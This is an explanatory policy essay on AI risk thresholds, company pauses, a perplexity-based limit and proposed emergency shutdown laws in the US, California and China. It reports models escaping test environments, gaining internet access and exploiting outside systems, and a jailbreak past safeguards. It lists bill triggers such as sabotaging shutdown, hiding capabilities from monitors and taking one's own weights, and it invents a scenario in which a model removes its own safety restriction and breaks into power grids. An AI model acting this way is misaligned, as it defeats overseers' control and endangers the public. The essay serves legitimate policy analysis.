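Anthropic had revised the higher threshold in May, saying that the new wording better matched the threat it had in mind. That may well be true, but the company writes the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and bears the cost of any delay, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether a revision was an honest correction or just suited the company.

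### Pauses that nobody had promised

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. Axios reported the pause and the company's plan to rewrite its safety rules. In a broader pause from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

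OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company now runs its most advanced training without a live internet connection and has its strongest models keep testing the barriers for weaknesses. A central system can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

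No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This gives some support to Anthropic's earlier argument that one company cannot gain much time by acting alone.

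The May 2025 safeguards fulfilled a promise, whereas OpenAI paused in September because something had already gone wrong, and Anthropic's November delay was at its managers' discretion. Such decisions can be wise, and no biology test would have revealed the failure that OpenAI's pause addressed. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a voluntary pause came too late or ended too soon, because no condition was set in advance to compare it with.

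### Can capability serve as an indicator?

A capability test can overstate the danger, as Anthropic's quick biology tests may have done, because answering questions about a virus is easier than growing one. A test can also understate the danger. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques that a determined user would try, such as letting a model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. Users with access to a model's weights can also improve it after release by fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than the original training. Models may also perform differently when tested, and repeating the same test would not remove that error.

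The date at which a capability appears to arrive can depend on how it is measured. As developers scaled up GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, its average error in predicting text fell smoothly. Its scores on an arithmetic test, however, stayed close to zero in the early versions and then rose sharply at around 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers think that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit even if the model is improving. They may be right about the cause, but the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one for a trigger, because a weapon that almost works still fails. The drawback is that this score gives less warning.

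Thresholds can be difficult to apply. Anthropic's policy has one for models that automate AI research. A model meets it if it could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably involve automation. If progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain a year, from three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, double speed would mean two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Someone would then have to judge how much of this came from automation and how much from extra staff or equipment.

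In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In its July policy, Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. An industry-wide measure such as Mehta's Capability Surge Index would have the same problems, because it relies partly on the same kinds of test.

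Capability is therefore a good enough trigger for starting an investigation or justifying extra safeguards, but it is too uncertain to stop a model automatically the way a large fall in the S&P 500 stops trading. A company or regulator that uses it also has to leave a margin for error and delay.

### How much margin a trigger needs

If putting safeguards in place takes time, the trigger has to come before the danger does. A simple formula shows by how much:

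threshold = danger level − (growth rate × response time) − measurement error.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, if a response takes six months, the threshold needs to be 14 × 0.5, or 7 points, below the dangerous score, before any allowance for error. Suppose, for illustration, that serious danger began at 200 and that scores could be wrong by 3 points. The threshold would be 200 − 7 − 3, or 190.

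This assumes steady growth, but scores jump when new models are released. *The Epoch Brief* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record. A jump of that size equals about four months of growth at the trend rate. If the best model scored just under 190 and its successor scored five points more, only about two of the seven points would be left. That is roughly seven weeks of growth, and the response takes six months.

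The margin also depends on the growth rate and the response time. If growth doubled, which is the situation Anthropic's research threshold describes, the six-month response would need a margin of 14 points. If legislators waited for the trigger before starting on a law that took 24 months, they would need 28 points even at the present growth rate.

Nobody knows what score on this index marks a dangerous model, and there may be no single score that does. Two models with the same overall score can differ greatly in their knowledge of biology or computer security. The formula is more useful for exposing assumptions, because a company that claims to have enough warning should be able to say how long its response takes and how fast it expects models to improve.

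Anthropic's first policy called for tests that would leave a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024, the company reported that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its methods. It relied on rough predictions instead, reasoning that capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly.

### The perplexity proposal

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

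To calculate it, testers give the model a text and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. For n words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

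Perplexity, a measure of a model's prediction error, has two advantages as an indicator. A computer can calculate it without anyone judging the model's answers, and it falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, so companies could see a limit approaching. But it gives little warning of a dangerous ability that appears all at once. GPT-3's arithmetic, for example, improved suddenly while its prediction error fell gradually.

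Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. His views carry some weight because he helped discover the regular relationship between compute and prediction error.

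The most damaging objection to a limit on perplexity seems to be the one about reinforcement learning. This training can make a model much better at long tasks, such as finding flaws in software, without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could keep raising its models' abilities while their official perplexity barely changed. The limit would probably be easy to game too, because a company could stay within it by making its model look worse at prediction, which takes little skill. Companies would need a second limit on what models can do, and would have to agree on the capability tests that perplexity was supposed to let them avoid.

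## Proposed emergency powers over AI

The three state laws let officials demand reports and seek fines, but not stop a model. Several proposals made in 2026 would add that power. They differ on whether an official would have to wait for an incident, show that a catastrophe is close, or show only that a model could cause one. None was law in early December 2026.

### The order of June 12

The US government has already used a power written for another purpose to restrict access to two AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) says the department cited a national security concern without disclosing what it was. By the senators' account, the concern was a narrow "jailbreak," a way around a model's safeguards. The order took effect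 immediately, and because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, it disabled both models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the restrictions were imposed under export controls and ended on June 30, and that access returned the next day.

Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a false alarm, because the department published neither a condition nor its evidence. The order went further than its wording and also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It could therefore have kept some of the people best placed to fix the flaw from working on it, much as the emergency rules of February 2020 held back laboratories with working tests.

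The senators accepted that the government "cannot be passive" about such capabilities but objected to the process. Without an AI emergency law, officials worried about a model will use whatever other law is available.

### The three main texts

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, dates from the same day. The terms described below are from its July text, which was later revised. In October, Anthropic confirmed a Politico report that it was circulating its own draft bill.

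| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | A "covered incident" has occurred | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Decider | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Commerce secretary, after consulting an under secretary | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
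| Evidence | The secretary's determination | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with reasons | Whatever the judge requires |
| Order | Any proportionate action, up to a shutdown | Suspension or restriction of development, release or internal use | Suspension |
| Court review | Appeals court in Washington, on a petition filed within 60 days | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | A judge decides beforehand |
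| Exit rule | None | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, renewable | None reported |
| Maximum fine for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, with up to 10 years in prison for willful violations | None reported |

Both House bills set far larger fines than the $1 million that the states can seek for a first violation. The Kill Switch Act covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from large AI systems. A company earning that minimum would owe a full year of that revenue in fines after defying an order for 25 days. Lesser violations, such as failing to report an incident, would carry fines of up to $2 million a day.

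### When an incident must come first

Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary cannot act on a forecast. The secretary must determine that a covered incident has occurred, outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage.
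- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires any harm, so the bill could apply sooner than its casualty figure suggests. Some of its conditions are also about as easy to check as the action levels at a nuclear plant. For example, one loss-of-control scenario is a system gaining access to its own weights without authorization, which investigators could often confirm from records.

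The general definition of loss of control is much too broad. Read literally, it covers a sales chatbot that learns to flatter customers when its owner wanted it to inform them. The only real limit on which incidents count is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should stop the secretary from shutting down the chatbot's underlying model.

The exemption for testing may also cause trouble. The Governor of California's announcement of the state's proposals, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. A company could argue that such an incident happened during structured testing and is therefore exempt. The bill requires "red-teaming," one form of structured testing, to take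 place in a controlled environment, so the exemption for red-teaming should end when a model gets out. But the bill does not define the other forms. Adding a sentence to the bill could settle whether the exemption still applies after a model escapes.

Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. A company could therefore spend two weeks investigating an incident before telling the secretary, the only official with power to order a shutdown. The secretary could act sooner on information from another source.

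Lieu's description of the bill is broader than its text. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm," which would be a capability trigger. Under the text, the secretary can give an order only after an incident. The bill also directs the secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to take graduated measures, such as slowing a system down, when there is credible evidence that an incident may happen.

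### What "imminent" means

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act before anything has gone wrong. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to come from the model giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

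The bill then defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is years away. A model that can give terrorists useful help they couldn't get elsewhere presents a risk today, even if no terrorist has asked for it. On that reading, the secretary could stop a model because of its capability alone. A court might well give "imminent" its ordinary meaning instead. The drafters could avoid the dispute by stating whether the harm must be close in time, and how close.

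The emergency power applies to any developer, whatever its revenue, that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, even if the model has not been released. This is wider than the Kill Switch Act, which leaves out companies that sell no access to their systems. An under secretary could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it, so the government would have no way to extend the power to smaller training runs as better algorithms let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute.

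*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on an online forum, objects that under the bill officials would see a lot but could "only act on large events." Three of the four kinds of incident in the bill, including theft of a model's weights and loss of control, require no harm, but an emergency order requires a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The essay describes the emergency section fairly, unless a court accepts the looser reading of "imminent."

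Anthropic's draft has the same figures and a similar list of causes: a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its creator's control. Outside evaluators from a Commerce Department registry could assess AI companies. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the department, which is a long time for such a threat compared with the half hour a nuclear plant gets.

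### Capability and self-improvement in California

California Governor Gavin Newsom's recommendations of November 18 include a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also require companies to develop verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. The announcement does not specify which official would give the order or what evidence that official would need.

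The recommendations go further than the federal bills by proposing that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The activity itself would trigger the power, which would give much more lead time than requiring someone to show that a particular catastrophe was close. But the trigger would be hard to apply, because AI already writes much of the leading companies' code and somebody would have to decide how much human input is enough. Anthropic had difficulty deciding whether its models had automated its research, which suggests that the answer will not be obvious.

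A proposed California ballot initiative has the most explicit capability trigger. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, a new commission could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delay an "AI capability expansion" after a company gave notice of one. The initiative's text, in the California Attorney General's *AI Worker Protection*, would have the commission use measurable criteria to define a Frontier Capability Threshold, the level at which AI systems pose a material risk of certain harms. The commission could then update the threshold without waiting for the legislature, but the hardest question, where to set it, would be left until after voters had approved the power.

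### One invented incident

Suppose a company sells access to a model large enough to be covered by all three federal proposals. In January its staff find that the model can break into power companies' control systems. The next table shows what officials could do as things get worse.

| Event | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 5: a test reveals the capability | No order, because nothing has happened outside a test | Order possible only on the loose reading of "imminent" | Probably no order |
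| January 12: during routine work, the model removes one of its own safety restrictions without permission | Order possible | Order possible only if the secretary finds a risk of catastrophe | Probably no order |
| January 20: the model enters a power company's network, and engineers fear a blackout that could kill hundreds | Order possible | Order possible | Order possible if a judge agrees |
| January 22: a smaller blackout has killed 12 people and cost $150 million, and engineers have cut the model off | Order possible | Order possible only if something worse may follow | Same as the FRONTIER Act |

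California's commission might have been able to act on January 5 if the company had been planning an expansion and the test result had put the model above the threshold. The state's proposed shutdown power would presumably be available by January 20.

The Kill Switch Act permits an order eight days before the other two proposals clearly do, even though its casualty figure makes it look like the slowest of the three. It would still allow a shutdown on January 22, when the others might not, because 12 deaths and $150 million are far below their thresholds. But if the model had behaved perfectly and a terrorist had been about to use it to cause the blackout, the Act would have allowed no order in advance. It might not have allowed one afterward either, because its harm condition covers only conduct that the developer or operator did not intend, and the terrorist might count as the operator.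 Congress could combine the two approaches by allowing orders based on a list of checkable incidents when models misbehave and on a forecast of serious harm when people misuse them.

### Who decides, and on what evidence?

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

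The House bills each name a decider, but not the same one, so if Congress passed both, a company could receive orders from two departments under two different conditions. The bills are much weaker on evidence. The Kill Switch Act sets no standard of proof. It requires the secretary to send Congress a report, with no deadline, but not to give the company reasons. The FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the secretary has already published methods for making one.

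Under the cost-loss rule, the secretary would weigh the damage that an order does, which could be very large for a model that hospitals and banks rely on, but neither bill requires this. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary considers disruption to critical infrastructure when writing general rules, but judges a particular order only against the seriousness of the incident. The FRONTIER Act includes a comparison of benefits and risks in its ordinary audits of the largest developers, but not in its emergency section. It does allow orders limited to particular users or uses, though the June order was also narrow as written and still disabled both models.

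The FRONTIER Act's procedure is otherwise fairly careful. A provisional order can take effect at once. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to show the company the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it, although the secretary may pick the hearing officer. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The secretary must also lift an order once the danger has passed, respond within 14 days to a company's request to lift it, and notify Congress of every order within three days.

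But a court cannot review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one, unless the company argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the secretary lets the provisional order lapse, a judge may never consider whether the evidence justified it. The suspension of June 2026 lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have begun and ended without a court reviewing the evidence. The secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts, which limits any abuse to 45 days, though that could still ruin a company with one main product.

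Under the Kill Switch Act, a company can go to court immediately, but the order has no end date. The company may ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The secretary can therefore keep a model off indefinitely by doing nothing, unless a court intervenes. An automatic expiry, with a fresh finding for each extension, would be a simple fix.

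Anthropic's draft avoids most of these problems by having a judge make the decision. The drawback is speed, and press reports of the draft mention no deadline for a ruling. Congress could set a 24-hour limit, as it did in its law on failing financial firms.

### Would the power become routine?

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Frazier (2026) raises the broader objection that fear of AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Public opinion gives him some reason to worry, because an official who shut down a model would probably find plenty of support. In a poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite, six in ten American adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half want development paused.

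Waiting for an actual emergency would defeat the purpose of a power meant to prevent one. Frazier's concern is more convincing if it is about the difficulty of proving a prediction wrong. An official who predicts a catastrophe and stops a model can claim success when no catastrophe follows, then renew the order on the same prediction. Presidents have renewed national emergencies for decades, which suggests that requiring a new finding every 90 days will not restrain someone who wants to keep the power.

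The sponsors have mostly answered by arguing in general terms that the government should have the power. Congressman Ted Lieu argues in his office's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models." Moran adds that AI should keep advancing but that people must remain able to control it. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the act, calls it "a targeted bill" with uniform standards.

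Lieu's point about process is a better reply to Frazier than it may seem, because officials used emergency-style powers against Anthropic twice in 2026 without any AI emergency law. A statute with a stated condition for use and a time limit could reduce such improvisation, but only if it replaced the older powers rather than adding to them.

The FRONTIER Act would be the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also bar officials from claiming the same authority under another law, such as the IEEPA sanctions law, unless that law expressly refers to the bill. But an official could avoid this restriction by giving a different reason for limiting a model. The June order cited national security, so the department could probably issue it again even if the bill became law.

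The ban in Anthropic's draft seems broader, since it reportedly stops any other department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. But the June order came from the Commerce Department itself, so unless the ban also covers that department's export controls, it would leave out the power used to shut off Anthropic's models.

### Is Anthropic's bar too high?

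Press coverage of Anthropic's draft focused on its threshold. The News International noted that 50 casualties or $1 billion is a high standard and that Anthropic, which the law would regulate, had written it. In *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Tom's Hardware asked whether the bill would be enough to keep a model from going out of control. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the draft represented the policy framework the company had been promoting since June, and called the policies "sensible."

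The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 use the same figures. But SB 53 uses them mostly to determine which risks a company must write about, and a high threshold does less damage there than in a law that sets out when the government may intervene.

A threshold based only on the size of the harm also ignores how likely it is. Suppose one model is almost certain to cause 40 deaths, while another has a 1% chance of causing 10,000. The second danger is worse on average, with 100 expected deaths, and a power that covers it is worth having. But no official could use Anthropic's draft against the first model, however strong the evidence. The draft also reportedly stops other agencies from suspending any model, so they couldn't use other laws to suspend this one. Either the high threshold or the ban would be easier to defend without the other.

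The October draft also appears narrower than the framework it came from. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework would have let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm." The draft requires the risk to be imminent. A model could pose a significant risk for months before anyone could show that an attack was close, and by then blocking its release might be too late. A good reason for the stricter word is that it makes the power harder to misuse, and Anthropic had seen two federal departments act against it that year, but the stricter word would also cost AI companies less.

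### An order needs something behind it

An emergency order works only if the company has a tested way to carry it out. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain one, and would require the homeland security secretary to verify afterward that the company had obeyed. California's plans would have to be verified in advance, which is better because faults could be found before an emergency. Neither House bill requires officials and companies to practice together, as nuclear plants and local authorities must. Joint drills would show officials how many other services depend on the model.

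### Status in December 2026

The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act had not passed either house. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

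The September draft of a separate Senate bill would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the election. By November 19, the SAFE AI Act had reached the outline stage. Anthropic was showing a draft of its own text to lawmakers.

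One obstacle is that Democrats have resisted overriding state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The act does not list shutdown orders, so California might still be able to create its emergency power. But the state could lose the reports and audits it would use to decide when to exercise that power.

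California's proposals are recommendations, and the legislature would have to turn them into law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign or veto a bill.

### Proposals beyond the United States

China's emergency system has four stages (prevention, warning, response and recovery), and Chinese authorities have begun to extend it to AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests using the kind of safety policies that Western AI companies already publish for the first two stages. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before release and plan safeguards that become stricter as the level of danger rises. This would put if-then commitments inside a government emergency plan, where a company could not drop them as easily as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

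The idea fits China's system well, because Chinese emergency law already uses four warning colors, from blue to red. An official could raise a blue or yellow warning without declaring a full emergency, an option that WHO's committee lacked in January 2020. But the thresholds would be no easier to measure in China than elsewhere, and a Chinese company would be less likely than an American one to get a mistaken order overturned in court.

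A national order may not be enough when a model has users in dozens of countries. Gomez and colleagues (2026) have proposed criteria for when an AI incident calls for international escalation. Such criteria would fill a gap in the American bills, since neither the Kill Switch Act nor the emergency section of the FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to tell another government about an order. In the invented incident, power companies abroad might run the same control systems, and they would need a warning on January 12 or 20. Criteria based on the number of deaths or affected countries would trigger a warning only after January 22. A better criterion would be whether systems elsewhere use the same model or have the same weakness, which the developer could usually determine within hours.
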